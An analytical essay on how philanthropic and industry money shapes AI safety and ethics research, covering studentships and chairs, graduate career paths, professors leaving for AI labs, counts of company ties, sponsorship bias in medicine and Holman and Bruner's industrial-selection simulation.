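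A better method, used by economists, is to compare applicants who just won funding with those who just missed it. If a committee ranks the applicants and funds the top twenty, the person ranked twentieth is hardly better than the person ranked twenty-first. So if those just above the cutoff later have different careers from those just below it, the funding is the most likely reason.

Brian Jacob and Lars Lefgren used this method to study people who applied for postdoctoral training grants from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) between 1980 and 2000. They reported in 2011 that a grant led to about one additional publication over the next five years, an increase of about 20%. That gain is worthwhile but much smaller than a simple comparison of winners with everyone else would suggest.

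Pierre Azoulay, Wesley Greenblatt and Misty Heggeness found a larger effect in a 2021 paper. They followed 3,075 medical graduates who had applied to an NIH research training programme during the Vietnam War. Participants were twice as likely to choose a research-focused job afterwards as similar applicants who had passed the first screening but did not get a place. The comparison is weaker than Jacob and Lefgren's, because the final selectors may have noticed qualities that the records don't show.

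Neither study covers doctorates, in AI or any other field, but the contrast between them suggests that funding may change careers more when recipients would otherwise leave research. A scientist who misses out on a postdoctoral grant can often continue in another laboratory, whereas a young doctor who misses out on research training can have a good career in a hospital. A strong computing student who fails to win a safety fellowship seems more like the scientist. A studentship might make considerably more difference to a mathematician who would otherwise go into finance, or a lawyer who would otherwise join a firm, because they, like the doctor, have careers available outside research.

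AI safety funders could run the comparison themselves. The Future of Life Institute draws up a shortlist each year and pays shortlisted applicants' university application fees, so it should know who nearly won. It has only two or three winners a year, so a result from its records alone would be very imprecise, but several funders could pool their records.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, a donor pays for 100 studentships at $250,000 each, a total of $25 million. Eighty students finish, 48 of them stay in AI safety, and 24 of those 48 work outside companies. Half of the 24 would have done so without the money, so the donor has added 12 independent researchers at about $2.1 million each.

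All these numbers are invented, although the price is close to what Open Philanthropy paid. The table changes one assumption at a time and holds the others fixed.

| Assumption | Value in the example | Range tried | Independent researchers added | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students who finish | 80% | 60% to 90% | 9 to 13.5 | $2.8 million to $1.9 million |
| Finishers who stay in the field | 60% | 40% to 80% | 8 to 16 | $3.1 million to $1.6 million |
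| Stayers who work outside companies | 50% | 30% to 70% | 7.2 to 16.8 | $3.5 million to $1.5 million |
| Of those, people who would not be there without the money | 50% | 10% to 90% | 2.4 to 21.6 | $10.4 million to $1.2 million |

The last assumption affects the answer most because it is the most uncertain. Halving any of the four percentages would halve the result, but the first three can be checked more easily. Universities can look up how many of their students finished, and surveys can show where they work. The last percentage ranges from 10% to 90% because nobody observes what those students would have done otherwise.

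The donor also has to decide whether graduates who work on safety inside companies count. If they do, all 48 who stay in the field count, and if half of them would have done this work anyway, she has added 24 people at about $1 million each. The Future of Life Institute would not accept that calculation, because it believes even a safety job at one of these companies does more harm than good. Two funders with identical results could disagree by a factor of two about how much each added researcher cost.

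The example leaves out two effects. A graduate who becomes a professor, as Jin did, trains students of her own, which lowers the cost of each added researcher. But a funded student may also take a place that the supervisor would otherwise have given to someone equally interested in safety, which raises it.

### Chairs and the shortage of supervisors

If professors supervise about four doctoral students each, the hundred students in the example need 25 professors who are able and willing to supervise safety research, and the field may have few such professors available.

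In late 2025, MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. It concluded that many talented junior researchers were entering the field but organisations lacked senior people to supervise them. An organisation with money to hire might still turn away a promising beginner and wait for someone who could work alone. The interviews were mostly about technical work, and MATS Research describes the result as a synthesis of impressions. Because it trains junior researchers, it also has an interest in concluding that training programmes are valuable. But a shortage of supervisors is not an especially convenient finding for it, which makes that finding more believable.

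This changes the case for field-building but doesn't defeat it. The field seems to be short of experienced researchers rather than people who want to become researchers. Studentships at first add more beginners, and they ease the shortage only once some of those beginners are good enough to supervise others, perhaps ten years later.

One advantage of a doctorate is that five years should be long enough to distinguish an independent researcher from one who does well under close supervision. Some of the people MATS Research interviewed said that a three-month project was often too short for this. However, the same employers had little use for ordinary academic references, because professors tend to praise all their students. They trusted assessments from safety researchers they knew. A studentship with a well-known safety researcher may therefore be much more useful to a future employer than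 the same money spent in a department where nobody works on safety.

A chair addresses the shortage more directly if it pays for an additional professor. If her salary and benefits cost $250,000 a year, a donor would need to give about $5.6 million to cover them permanently at the University of Minnesota's payout rate of 4.5%. That is nearly three times the price of a chair at Oregon. If she supervises four students at a time and each takes five years, she will train sixteen in twenty years, and their funding will be an additional cost.

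Even hiring this professor may not add a researcher to the field. If Cambridge hires her from Edinburgh, the number of safety professors rises only if Edinburgh replaces her with another one. The donor can make an increase more likely by funding a junior post, or a chair for someone from a neighbouring subject, such as security or statistics, who wants to move into safety. But universities usually prefer to give endowed chairs to well-known researchers, and in a small field those researchers already have jobs.

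### Where new graduates go

Companies hire most people with new AI doctorates in the United States and Canada, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Of the 442 people who finished AI doctorates in 2024 and went into industry, academia or government, 288 (65%) joined companies, down from 77% in 2022. One of the report's headline findings describes the industry share as flat, but its figures show that the share fell while the number of people stayed roughly flat, at 280 in 2022 and 288 in 2024. The number entering academia rose from 79 to 145 over the same period.

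Over a longer period, the share going into industry has risen. In *Study: Industry now dominates AI research*, Eastwood summarises 2023 work by Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson, who found that roughly 70% of AI PhD graduates were going into industry, compared with 20% two decades earlier. The fall in industry's share from 77% to 65% is a real change, but about two in three graduates still go to companies.

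It is too early to call the change a revival of academic careers, because the academic jobs in these figures can include temporary postdoctoral posts, whose holders may join a company two years later. Stanford HAI thinks the figures challenge the idea of a brain drain from universities, but they may instead reflect a rise in the number of new PhDs, from 362 to 442, while companies hired about as many as before.

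The figures cover all AI specialists and do not separate those who work on ethics or safety. If graduates in the invented example followed the general pattern, 35% of those who stayed in the field would work outside companies, instead of half. The donor would gain about eight independent researchers, at $3 million each. Safety graduates could be less willing than others to join a company that builds the systems they worry about, or more willing because the systems are there.

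### Professors who leave

The figures for new graduates stop in 2024, and more recent reports are mostly about professors. *The Atlantic* found over 80 current and former professors at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind, according to *Le Big Tech svuotano le università* (2026), an Italian account of the article. They included a philosopher from the University of Texas at Austin and the head of electrical engineering and computer science at Berkeley. The total is probably an undercount, and it comes without an equivalent figure for earlier years or the number of professors who stayed.

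Some of the professors leaving for AI companies might have supervised safety students. In July 2026 Meta hired Sanmi Koyejo from Stanford and Bo Li from the University of Illinois, both known for research on trustworthy machine learning. 张's *美国顶尖教授批量离校加入OpenAI、Anthropic等AI巨头*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *The Information*, reports both moves.

Pay is part of the explanation. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Attention and Money Is All You Need* summarises a study that followed 42,000 AI researchers in the United States over two decades. Researchers who moved permanently from universities to companies earned 63% more than similar people who changed jobs within academia. The best-paid 1% in industry made $1.94 million a year (in 2015 dollars), compared with $392,000 for the best-paid 1% in academia. The stipend that comes with an endowed chair is unlikely to keep researchers in academia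 when the gap is this large.

Computing power may matter as much as salary. Joey Gonzalez, a computer science professor at Berkeley quoted in Zhang's article, said it would be very hard to give up a company's research resources and return to working with poorly equipped graduate students. He expects most colleagues on leave at AI laboratories to stay there. If he is right, a donor who wants to keep a professor at a university should consider paying for computing as well as the chair.

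Gofman and Jin (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*, studied AI professors who left universities between 2004 and 2018. They found that students from the affected universities founded fewer AI startups and raised less money for them. The effect was significant for departures of tenured professors, professors at top universities and specialists in deep learning, the technique behind today's leading AI systems. Gofman and Jin also tested whether a shock to the city or the university, such as a weak local economy, had both driven away professors and discouraged founders, and considered this unlikely. They think the effect arose because the founders learned less about AI.

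If students learned less about AI because their professors had left, future safety researchers probably did too. They might even lose more than future founders, since a founder can hire people with the knowledge she lacks, while a doctoral student has to acquire it herself. Founding a company is still different from doing safety research, and a new AI startup may not help safety at all.

### Do companies gain what universities lose?

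Some moves to industry bring new people into AI safety. *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* (Tiku, 2026) reported that Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, won the most prestigious prize in mathematics in July 2026 and announced minutes later that he was joining OpenAI's safety division. His move left no chair in AI safety vacant. Mathematics has lost some of his time, but a funder concerned about AI safety might consider that worthwhile.

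Some safety work can also be done only inside companies. MATS Research gives the example of putting a safety method into a commercial model, where engineers have to make harmful answers rarer without making the model worse at coding or following instructions. An outside researcher can invent the method, but can't test whether it works in the full system unless the company gives her access.

Researchers who left universities permanently for companies went on to publish 65% fewer papers a year and were awarded over six times as many patents, according to a study summarised by the Becker Friedman Institute. *The private sector is hoarding AI researchers*, a separate analysis of publication records, found that young, highly cited scholars were the most likely to move and that their later papers tended to be less novel and less influential. Some of these people may have moved because they were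 already tired of writing papers, so the new job may not have caused the whole drop in publications.

The loss might be smaller for safety research. According to *Le Big Tech svuotano le università*, the research AI companies still publish tends to be about safety rather than what their most advanced models can do. A safety researcher at a company may therefore publish more than a colleague who builds the models, but the company still has more control over which of her results appear.

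AI ethics and policy have more to lose when academics move to companies. Google and Anthropic hired three economics professors between May and July 2026 to work on AI's effect on jobs, and Tiku found observers who worried that company backing could distort how such researchers approach their work. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, argues more broadly that as AI companies draw professors and students away from universities, society risks losing the expertise to govern what the companies build. A government seeking advice on how to regulate Anthropic will want to hear from economists outside the company as well as those it employs.

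Whether a graduate's move to a company is a loss depends mainly on what she does there and what the funder wanted. A professor's move is harder to make up for, because several students may lose their supervisor and the field seems to be short of supervisors. The professor may come back with knowledge that no university could have given her and that would be valuable to her students. At the moment this is mostly a hope, and Gonzalez, who knows some of the people involved, doesn't share it.

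### Is there enough time?

A doctorate takes about five years in the United States and somewhat less in Britain, so a student who started in autumn 2026 will finish in about 2030 or 2031. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, during her second year. If the company succeeds and the system can also do safety research, her funder will have spent several years training her for work that a machine can do more cheaply.

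OpenAI may miss its target, and a system that can improve AI models may still be poor at deciding whether they are safe. But if there is a substantial chance that the most important decisions about AI safety will come before 2030, money that produces researchers in 2031 is worth less than money that produces them next year. Delay reduces the value of a chair even more, because the professor has to arrive, recruit students and train them before she has added anyone else.

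One reply is that doctoral students do research long before they graduate, so the invented example is wrong to count only those who have finished. Stephen Casper, Cynthia Chen and Usman Anwar were all in the Future of Life Institute's 2022 class, and by July 2023 they had published a joint paper on the limitations of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard method for training chatbots with people's judgements of their answers. A student funded from 2026 could publish useful papers by 2028.

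Another reply is that people will still have to judge what automated researchers produce. If an AI system writes a hundred papers arguing that its successor is safe, somebody has to work out which are right, and the developer should not be the only one who can. Automation would therefore make independent experts more valuable, even as it reduced the need for people to run experiments.

The interviews by MATS Research give this reply some support, but they are not encouraging for beginners. Experienced engineers were far better than junior ones at using AI tools, because they noticed when the code was badly designed, while junior engineers often accepted it uncritically. Employers expected that within two to five years they would need fewer juniors to carry out technical work and more people with good judgement about which research is worth doing. These are forecasts, and nobody has yet checked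 how accurate the ones in MATS's 2024 report were.

A doctorate could teach that kind of judgement, but people have usually learned it by doing the routine work that automation would take away. A student who lets an AI system run all her experiments may finish sooner but be less able to tell when one has gone wrong. Universities would have to change doctoral training as well as fund more of it.

A funder that wants more researchers quickly can support people who are nearly ready, such as a fourth-year doctoral student or a security researcher who wants to move into AI safety. The student will be useful soonest, but if she already works on safety, she is also the most likely to have continued without the money. The security researcher might need a year to learn the subject, but would probably have stayed in security without the funding.

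## How many researchers have company ties, and how does their work differ?

An academic can have ties to AI companies without leaving her university. She may have interned at Microsoft as a student, won a Google research award or written a paper with someone at Meta. Three studies have counted ties like these, in AI ethics, social media research and AI research generally. Their figures range from 10% to 97%, mostly because they count different things.

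### Ethicists in four computer science departments

*The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) compares technology companies' funding of universities with the tobacco industry's. Abdalla and Abdalla looked up 267 research professors of computer science at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and the University of Toronto, 49 of whom had published at least one paper on the ethics or social effects of AI between January 2015 and April 2020. They searched the professors' websites and CVs for ties to 14 companies, including Google, Facebook, Nvidia and OpenAI.

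The study counted a professor as having direct funding if she had ever won a grant or award from one of the companies. It counted her as having "any tie" if she had direct funding, if a company had paid for part of her graduate or postdoctoral training, or if she had ever worked for one, even as an intern or consultant.

| Professors | Direct funding, where known | Direct funding, counting unknowns as none | Any tie, where known | Any tie, counting unknowns as none |
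|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics authors | 19 of 33 (58%) | 39% | 32 of 33 (97%) | 65% |
| All AI faculty | 48 of 83 (58%) | 36% | 75 of 85 (88%) | 56% |
| All computer science faculty | 77 of 149 (52%) | 29% | 125 of 148 (84%) | 47% |

Abdalla and Abdalla could not find enough information to tell whether 16 of the 49 ethics authors had received direct funding. The share with direct funding could therefore be anywhere from 39%, if none of the 16 received any, to 71%, if all of them did. The percentages based only on professors whose funding status is known are probably too high, because one line on a website is enough to establish a tie, while only a full CV can rule one out.

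The 97% counts ethics authors who had at least some contact with companies. Thirteen of the 32 with a tie had no direct funding, so their tie was something else, possibly a summer job years earlier. Mohamed Abdalla, who discloses an internship at Google, would himself meet this definition. He and his co-author think that repeated, friendly contact with companies makes academics more likely to adopt the companies' view of what ethics is, but they do not claim that a student fellowship biases a professor ten years later.

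The comparison with other AI researchers is more informative. AI faculty as a whole had the same rate of direct funding as the ethics authors, 58%, so these figures give no sign that companies single out ethicists. Companies fund AI professors, and some AI professors write about ethics. The ethics authors were more likely to have any tie, by 97% to 88%, but in a group of 33 that is a difference of about three people. (The paper's breakdown of AI faculty by university repeats some of the ethics figures by mistake, so only the totals are usable.)

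The sample is also an odd selection of ethicists. It includes computer vision specialists who once wrote a paper on fairness but excludes philosophers and lawyers who have spent their careers on AI, because they work in other departments. All four universities are wealthy and well known, and the data stop in April 2020, before Anthropic was founded.

To look beyond computer science, Abdalla and Abdalla searched *Nature* and *Science* for opinion pieces on AI and society. They found 17, of which 10 had at least one author with a company tie, though articles with more authors are more likely to meet that criterion.

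Abdalla and Abdalla did not test whether ethicists with company ties write different papers from those without. Such a comparison would hardly have been possible under their broader definition of ties, which left only one professor without them.

### Social media research

A larger study in a neighbouring field did compare work with and without company ties. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined 295 papers by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and four related journals. A paper had a tie if, within the journal's disclosure period of three to five years, any of its authors had received funding from Meta, Google, Microsoft or X, worked for one of them, or collaborated with one of their employees.

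The study found company ties for 49% of the papers, but only 20% disclosed a tie anywhere in the text. Of the 227 papers whose authors explicitly declared no competing interests, 42% had a tie.

Some of these authors may not have known what to declare. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, says most scientists know they should report payments and shares but disagree about whether to report past grants, access to data and collaboration. Sander van der Linden, a Cambridge psychologist not involved in the study, called the extent of the hidden ties shocking but added that disclosure is less of a habit in the social sciences than in medicine, according to ERR Novaator's Estonian report on the study, *Pea kolmandik ühismeediauuringuid on varjatult seotud tehnoloogiafirmadega*.

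Bak-Coleman and colleagues found about the same mix of ties in papers that disclosed them as in papers that did not. This suggests that confusion about collaboration was not the main reason ties went undisclosed. If it were, authors would have disclosed funding more reliably than joint papers.

Only 21% of social media researchers had a detectable company tie, but they wrote or co-wrote half the papers. The ties were also concentrated within this group. If a company-year is one year of funding from or collaboration with one company, the top 10% of all authors had 79% of the company-years, and one author had 33. If the 21% had shared the total equally, the top 10% would have had roughly half. Authors with six or more papers in these journals almost always had a tie, so a doctoral student looking for a well-known supervisor without one would have had few people to ask.

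Of the 80 academics who edited papers in the sample, 34% had a company tie. These editors handled about a third of the papers that had an academic editor, and none of those papers disclosed the editor's tie. Of the papers they handled, 11% were by the editor's own recent co-authors, while no editor without ties handled a paper by a recent co-author. Some papers named their reviewers, and 30% of those 82 reviewers also had ties.

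Combining authors, editors and reviewers, Bak-Coleman and colleagues estimate that at most one paper in five was independent of industry from writing to publication. This is the weakest number in the study because they had to assume that each paper had two reviewers and that anonymous reviewers have ties as often as named ones. They also count every tie as influence, so a study of X would not count as independent if one reviewer had written a paper with a Google engineer three years earlier. They found that 66% of papers had an author or editor with a known tie, a figure that doesn't depend on assumptions about anonymous reviewers.

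#### Differences in topic and attention

Bak-Coleman and colleagues sorted the papers into five groups by which earlier work they cited. The share of papers with company ties was unusually high in research on why people share misinformation, unusually low in research on "platform dynamics", and about average in research on mental health, political behaviour and social network analysis. One would expect this pattern if companies preferred research that looks for the cause of a problem in users rather than in the product.

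However, each group had only 31 to 82 papers, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues chose the labels. The words that distinguish the platform dynamics papers concern the structure and dynamics of networks, so some of these papers may be about how information spreads between people rather than what a company's algorithm promotes.

Company ties were no more common in mental health research than elsewhere, even though companies have obvious reasons to care about it, since parents and politicians blame social media for harming teenagers. This doesn't settle whether companies influence the research, because the study compared researchers' topics but not their conclusions. A company might be happy with the number of mental health papers if enough of them were reassuring.

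Papers with company ties received about twice as much attention in citations, news stories and policy documents as papers without them. But papers on misinformation sharing, where ties were common, received about half as many citations per paper as those on platform dynamics. Company ties alone evidently don't make a subject popular with other researchers.

#### What the public record misses

For authors, Bak-Coleman and colleagues relied on public records, such as acknowledgements in papers and companies' announcements of awards. For editors, they also read CVs, which let them check how much the public records had missed. The public records showed only 14% of the years in which an editor had company funding (plausible range 5% to 25%).

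The 49% is therefore a minimum. Multiplying it by seven would give more than 100%, because many of the missing years belong to people the study had already counted. But some of the papers counted as independent must also have hidden ties. If those papers are spread evenly across topics, the real differences between company-tied and independent work are larger than the measured ones.

The study is a preprint, and Deutschlandfunk's *Die Datenapokalypse* noted that it had not yet passed peer review. Outsiders cannot easily check the company ties, because Bak-Coleman and colleagues have kept the data private to avoid identifying individuals.

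All this is indirect evidence about AI ethics and safety. The four companies do not include OpenAI or Anthropic, and AI researchers publish mostly at conferences, which have different editors and reviewers. Social media researchers also depend on platforms for data, while an AI researcher can download an open model and test it without asking anyone, which might make ties less common in AI. But technology companies have more use for computer scientists than for psychologists, which might make ties more common. The social media study shows that ties can be widespread and mostly invisible in a field that studies companies' products, but it can't be used to estimate the percentage of AI researchers who have them.

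### Papers that thank a company for money

Gnewuch, Wahle and colleagues (2025), in *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact*, analysed 49,811 papers from ten leading AI conferences, using a database that extracts funders' names from each paper's acknowledgements. Although the title refers to Big Tech, they counted any funder that was neither public nor non-profit, including small companies.

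Company-funded papers rose from 0.6% of the total in 1998 to 4% in 2016 and 11% in 2020, then fell to 9% in 2022. Over 2018–2022 the average was 10%, while governments and non-profits funded 51% and about 40% named no funder. (Gnewuch and colleagues say that their data begin in 1998, but their breakdown for 2018–2022 contains all 49,811 papers, so most of the results probably describe the later years.)

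The 10% is much lower than the other two studies' figures because it counts only support for a particular paper. Suppose a professor interned at Microsoft in 2012, won a Google award in 2020 and published a paper in 2022 whose acknowledgements mention only the National Science Foundation. Abdalla and Abdalla would count her as having a tie, as would Bak-Coleman and colleagues if her paper were in their field and journals. Gnewuch and colleagues would count the paper as publicly funded.

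Their method can also miss a company's own staff, because a salaried Google researcher may have no outside funder to acknowledge. They describe their figures as a lower bound. Their database did not include NeurIPS, one of the largest AI conferences.

#### The citation advantage

Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations and a mean of 304. Papers with public or non-profit funding had a median of 44 and a mean of 171, and papers with no named funder had a median of 10 and a mean of 49.

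The paper's summary reports that 12% of company-funded papers were highly cited, against 4% of publicly funded ones. This comparison is more dramatic than the medians but much less reliable, because each percentage is the group's h-index divided by its number of papers. Company-funded papers had an h-index of 570, meaning that 570 of them had at least 570 citations each, while publicly funded papers had an h-index of 893. A company-funded paper therefore needed 570 citations to count as highly cited, and a publicly funded one needed 893. The h-index also grows more slowly than the number of papers, so the company-funded group, which was smaller, would have had the higher percentage even if the papers were equally good.

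Type of funding explains little of the variation in how often papers are cited. Gnewuch and colleagues report a correlation of 0.133 between the two and interpret it as explaining 13.3% of the variation, but the share explained is the square of the correlation, which is less than 2%.

#### Insularity

Gnewuch and colleagues also conclude that company-funded research is insular, meaning that it mostly cites other company-funded research. The share of its citations that went to other company-funded papers was 2 percentage points above the average for the three funding groups. That average includes the company-funded papers, so the gap from the other two groups was about 3 points.

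But all three groups cited their own kind of work disproportionately, and the other two did so by more percentage points than company-funded papers. The trend does not look especially insular either, since the share of citations going to company-funded work grew by 41% in company-funded papers and by 44% in publicly funded ones between 2018 and 2022. Both shares probably grew in part because companies produce software and models that other researchers use, such as PyTorch, a programming library from Meta.

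Other differences were small. In company-funded papers, 77% of citations went to the ten fields they cited most, compared with 75% in publicly funded papers and 72% in unfunded ones. The work cited in company-funded papers was 4.79 years old on average, about seven weeks newer than the 4.92-year average for publicly funded papers.

Yamauchi and Katsurai (2024), in *Investigating Industry-Academia Collaboration in Artificial Intelligence*, found no significant difference in content between papers written jointly by company and university researchers and other papers. They collected 20,549 papers from two AI conferences between 2010 and 2023, of which 1,919 were joint papers. Academics led most of the joint papers.

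This is evidence against a large effect of company involvement on what AI researchers study, but it is much weaker evidence about ethics research. A broad comparison of topics would miss the change if an academic dropped a study of one company's hiring software and wrote about fairness in general, because both count as work on fairness. Yamauchi and Katsurai also looked only at where authors worked, so many papers in their comparison group may have had company funding.

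### Is there a count for AI safety?

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many AI safety researchers have company funding. The figures for ethicists cannot be used to estimate it, because the two fields have largely separate authors. Roytburg and Miller found that collaboration between the fields depends on a handful of people.

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* comes closest to measuring company ties in the field. It used a language model to find 2,328 safety papers among those accepted at three large conferences from 2019 to 2026. Google DeepMind had an author on 107 of them, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51. Together, the three companies had authors on at most about a tenth of the papers, since some papers may have authors from more than one of them. Open Philanthropy appeared in the acknowledgements of 120 papers, far more than any other charitable funder. The analysis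 gives no equivalent figure for company grants.

The study shows how much is unknown. In 2026, only 150 of the 954 safety papers with full text available had a detectable connection to any safety organisation or funder on its list. Most of the field's recent growth has come from researchers outside those organisations. Many of them presumably work in ordinary computer science departments like the ones Abdalla and Abdalla examined, where company funding was common.

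Companies' share of the research looks larger when the sample is narrower. *Real-world gaps in AI governance research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2026) compared five leading AI companies with a group of leading universities. In the 2025 version, the companies accounted for 255 of 693 papers on safety and reliability, or 37%, after adjusting for each side's contribution to joint papers. Safety and reliability made up 20% of the companies' research on generative AI and 14% of the universities', so by this measure the companies were not neglecting safety. But the category is broad, and it includes reliability, which customers pay for.

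*What holds AI safety together?* examined 200 influential safety papers that two doctoral students had picked by hand. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each produced more of them than any university did. But the companies were less central to the collaboration network than leading universities were, and a small group of authors who had worked in more than one sector linked much of the network.

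The social media study counts co-authorship with a company employee as a tie, so somebody could use these data to calculate the missing figure for safety, at least for collaboration. Funding ties would be harder to count, because a student may never hear about the gift to her department that pays her stipend, and papers may not acknowledge free access to a model.

### Did the money change the work?

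Even a perfect count of company ties would not show how they affect research. Suppose company-funded papers are cited twice as often as other papers. The funding may have caused the difference by paying for computing time that improved the research. But companies may also have chosen to fund researchers who were already well cited. Those researchers' papers would be cited more even if the money had no effect.

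The same problem affects comparisons of research topics. In a hypothetical group of 100 social media researchers, half study users and half study algorithms. A company that prefers research on users gives grants to 20 people who already do it. All 20 funded researchers then study users, compared with 30 of the 80 others, even though nobody has changed subject.

If the company instead picked its 20 at random, it might get ten of each kind, and the ten who studied algorithms might switch to users to please it. All 20 funded researchers would again study users, compared with 40 of the 80 others. Here the company would have changed what ten people worked on, whereas in the first case it only selected people who already studied users, a bias known as industrial selection. Someone counting afterwards would find a large gap in both cases and could not tell which had happened.

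Companies may also influence what academics study by controlling access to data. If a platform lets academics run experiments on users but not on its algorithm, they may choose the experiments they are able to do. Refusing the company's money would not remove this influence.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot distinguish these explanations, or tell whether fame leads to company ties or the reverse. Gnewuch and colleagues compare papers when they are published and have the same problem. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that funding changes what academics work on, but their figures show only who had ties.

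If researchers changed subject soon after their first company grant, that would suggest the money had an effect. The social media study recorded ties by year, so its data might show whether this happened. The timing would not be conclusive, because an academic who wants company money may change subject before she applies, and the change would then look like an interest she already had.

Comparing applicants who narrowly won funding with those who narrowly missed out, as economists have done for medical research grants, would better isolate the effect of winning a grant. It would still miss any changes that both groups made to their proposals to suit the funder. Companies rarely publish the names of unsuccessful applicants, but the National Science Foundation judged the proposals for its fairness programme with Amazon, so a public body should have the necessary records. Because the foundation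 paid for half the programme, the comparison would show the effect of winning a joint grant, not of Amazon's money alone.

Internal documents can show what a company hoped to achieve, which counts of papers cannot. O'Connor (2026), in *What is design bias in science, and why is Meta doing it?*, reports that newly released court documents contain explicit plans by Meta to influence findings through study design. O'Connor, a philosopher of science, is not a neutral reader of these documents because she co-authored the social media study.

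They still cannot show why a particular academic reached a particular conclusion. Candice Odgers studies adolescent mental health and thinks that the alarm about teenagers and social media goes beyond the evidence. After a newspaper article about the same documents, she wrote that Meta does not fund her research and had never approached her to shape what she says publicly (Odgers 2026, *No. I was not paid to critique the Anxious Generation*). Her view may be convenient for Meta, but that is not evidence that Meta paid her. Some researchers will reach conclusions that a company likes without its help, and the company can then choose to fund them.

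## How can funding shift a field without changing any researcher's mind?

Medicine has the best evidence on how company money affects results, because most trial reports name their funder and researchers have compared thousands of trials. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers comparing company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. Those papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (plausible range 17% to 37%) and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. If 50 of every 100 independent trials found that a drug worked, about 63 of every 100 sponsored trials would.

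Sloppy methods don't seem to explain the gap. Cochrane found no difference between sponsored and other studies in how well they assigned patients at random, followed them up or reported the planned outcomes. Sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who receives which treatment). But their conclusions matched their results less often, so favourable wording probably explains some of the gap in conclusions.

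The choice of question could account for more of it. A company can test its drug against a placebo instead of the best existing drug. It can also measure a surrogate outcome that is quick to observe, such as blood pressure, in place of the outcome patients care about, such as strokes. *Industry Funding by Itself is Not a Reason for Rating Down Studies* reports that Hughes and colleagues surveyed trials in three leading medical journals and found that company-funded trials did both more often and had positive results more often. Quality checks mostly cover how well researchers ran a trial, so they can miss that the trial asked an easy question.

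Companies design and run many of these trials themselves, so the medical figures may overstate the effect of a gift to a professor who designs her own study. The effect also seems somewhat weaker when companies share the cost. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of trials funded only by companies favoured the sponsor, compared with 80% of those funded by companies and others together. But these were famous trials, which may not be typical, and companies may prefer to share the cost when they are less sure of the result.

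### The same researcher, with and without company money

The gap is smaller in food science. Rao (2021), in *Industry-Funded Research and Bias in Food Science*, paid online workers to judge whether abstracts about whole grains reported good or bad news for health. Company-funded research was 4.1% more positive than other research on the same topic, and 8% to 9% more positive for corn, rice and wheat. Its quality was no worse, at least as measured by citations and journal standing. There was little sign that companies favoured topics where the news was usually good.

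Rao also looked at researchers who had written about the same topic both with and without company money. Their company-funded papers were still more positive. Industrial selection, in which companies pick researchers with convenient methods, could not produce this difference because the same people wrote both sets of papers. It is therefore at most part of the explanation. The companies may have picked the researchers' most promising projects, or the researchers may have described the results of those projects more warmly.

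But it is the part that honest researchers are least likely to notice.

### Heart drugs that killed patients

*Experimentation by Industrial Selection* (Holman and Bruner, 2017) uses the history of antiarrhythmic drugs to show how selection works. Because an irregular heartbeat comes before most heart attacks, many cardiologists in the 1970s and 1980s thought drugs to steady the heartbeat would save lives. In 1989 a large randomised trial found that the drugs it tested made patients much more likely to die. By one estimate, these drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, possibly hundreds of thousands.

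Cardiologists disagreed about how to test drugs for irregular heartbeats. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years and was expensive. Joel Morganroth measured whether the heartbeat became steadier, which took days or weeks. Drug companies funded Morganroth and others who used the quick method. These researchers published a lot, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels, and eventually researchers without company money used the quick method too.

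Morganroth held the same views before he worked with the companies, so he could truthfully say that their money had not changed his mind. Many company-funded researchers even helped lead the trial that exposed the danger.

Selection was only part of this history. The companies also convened a conference on how regulators should judge the drugs, arranged for Morganroth to chair it and kept researchers with other views off the programme. Another early enthusiast, Winkle, lost his contracts after he found signs of deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously. A younger cardiologist who heard about this might have decided to study something else, in which case the money would have changed her choice of research.

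### Holman and Bruner's model

Holman and Bruner built a computer simulation in which company money could not affect anyone's judgement, to test whether selection could still mislead a field.

1. Twenty scientists study two treatments. Treatment A succeeds 50% of the time and treatment B 45%, but the scientists don't know this. In the heart drug case, A is leaving the patient alone and B is the drug.
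2. Each scientist's methods make a treatment look better or worse than it is. The simulation draws her success rate with each treatment from a normal distribution, or bell curve, centred on the true rate. A wider curve means that methods differ more.
3. In each round, every scientist tests the treatment she currently thinks is better. At the start, the most productive can run 100 tests a round and the least productive 50. She then updates her beliefs using her own results and those of the colleagues she is in touch with.
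4. A company that sells B funds every scientist whose methods give B a success rate above 48%, three points higher than the truth. The money lets her run more tests, 20 or 100 extra a round in the versions they report.
5. In each round there is a 2% chance that one scientist, chosen at random, leaves. Her replacement copies the methods of somebody already in the field. The chance that she copies a particular colleague equals that colleague's share of the total output.

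Company funding made the scientists less likely to settle on the better treatment, and larger payments made this worse. Funded scientists produced more of the evidence that everybody else read and trained more of the newcomers.

A rough calculation shows how large the second effect can be. If the bell curve has a standard deviation of five percentage points, the company will fund about five of the twenty scientists. Without its money, those five would together have about a 25% chance of training the next newcomer. If the money lets each of them run 100 extra tests a round, that chance rises to about 44%.

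Scientists in the simulation do change their minds about the treatments, because they read one another's results. But each scientist's methods stay fixed, and she interprets evidence the same way whoever pays her.

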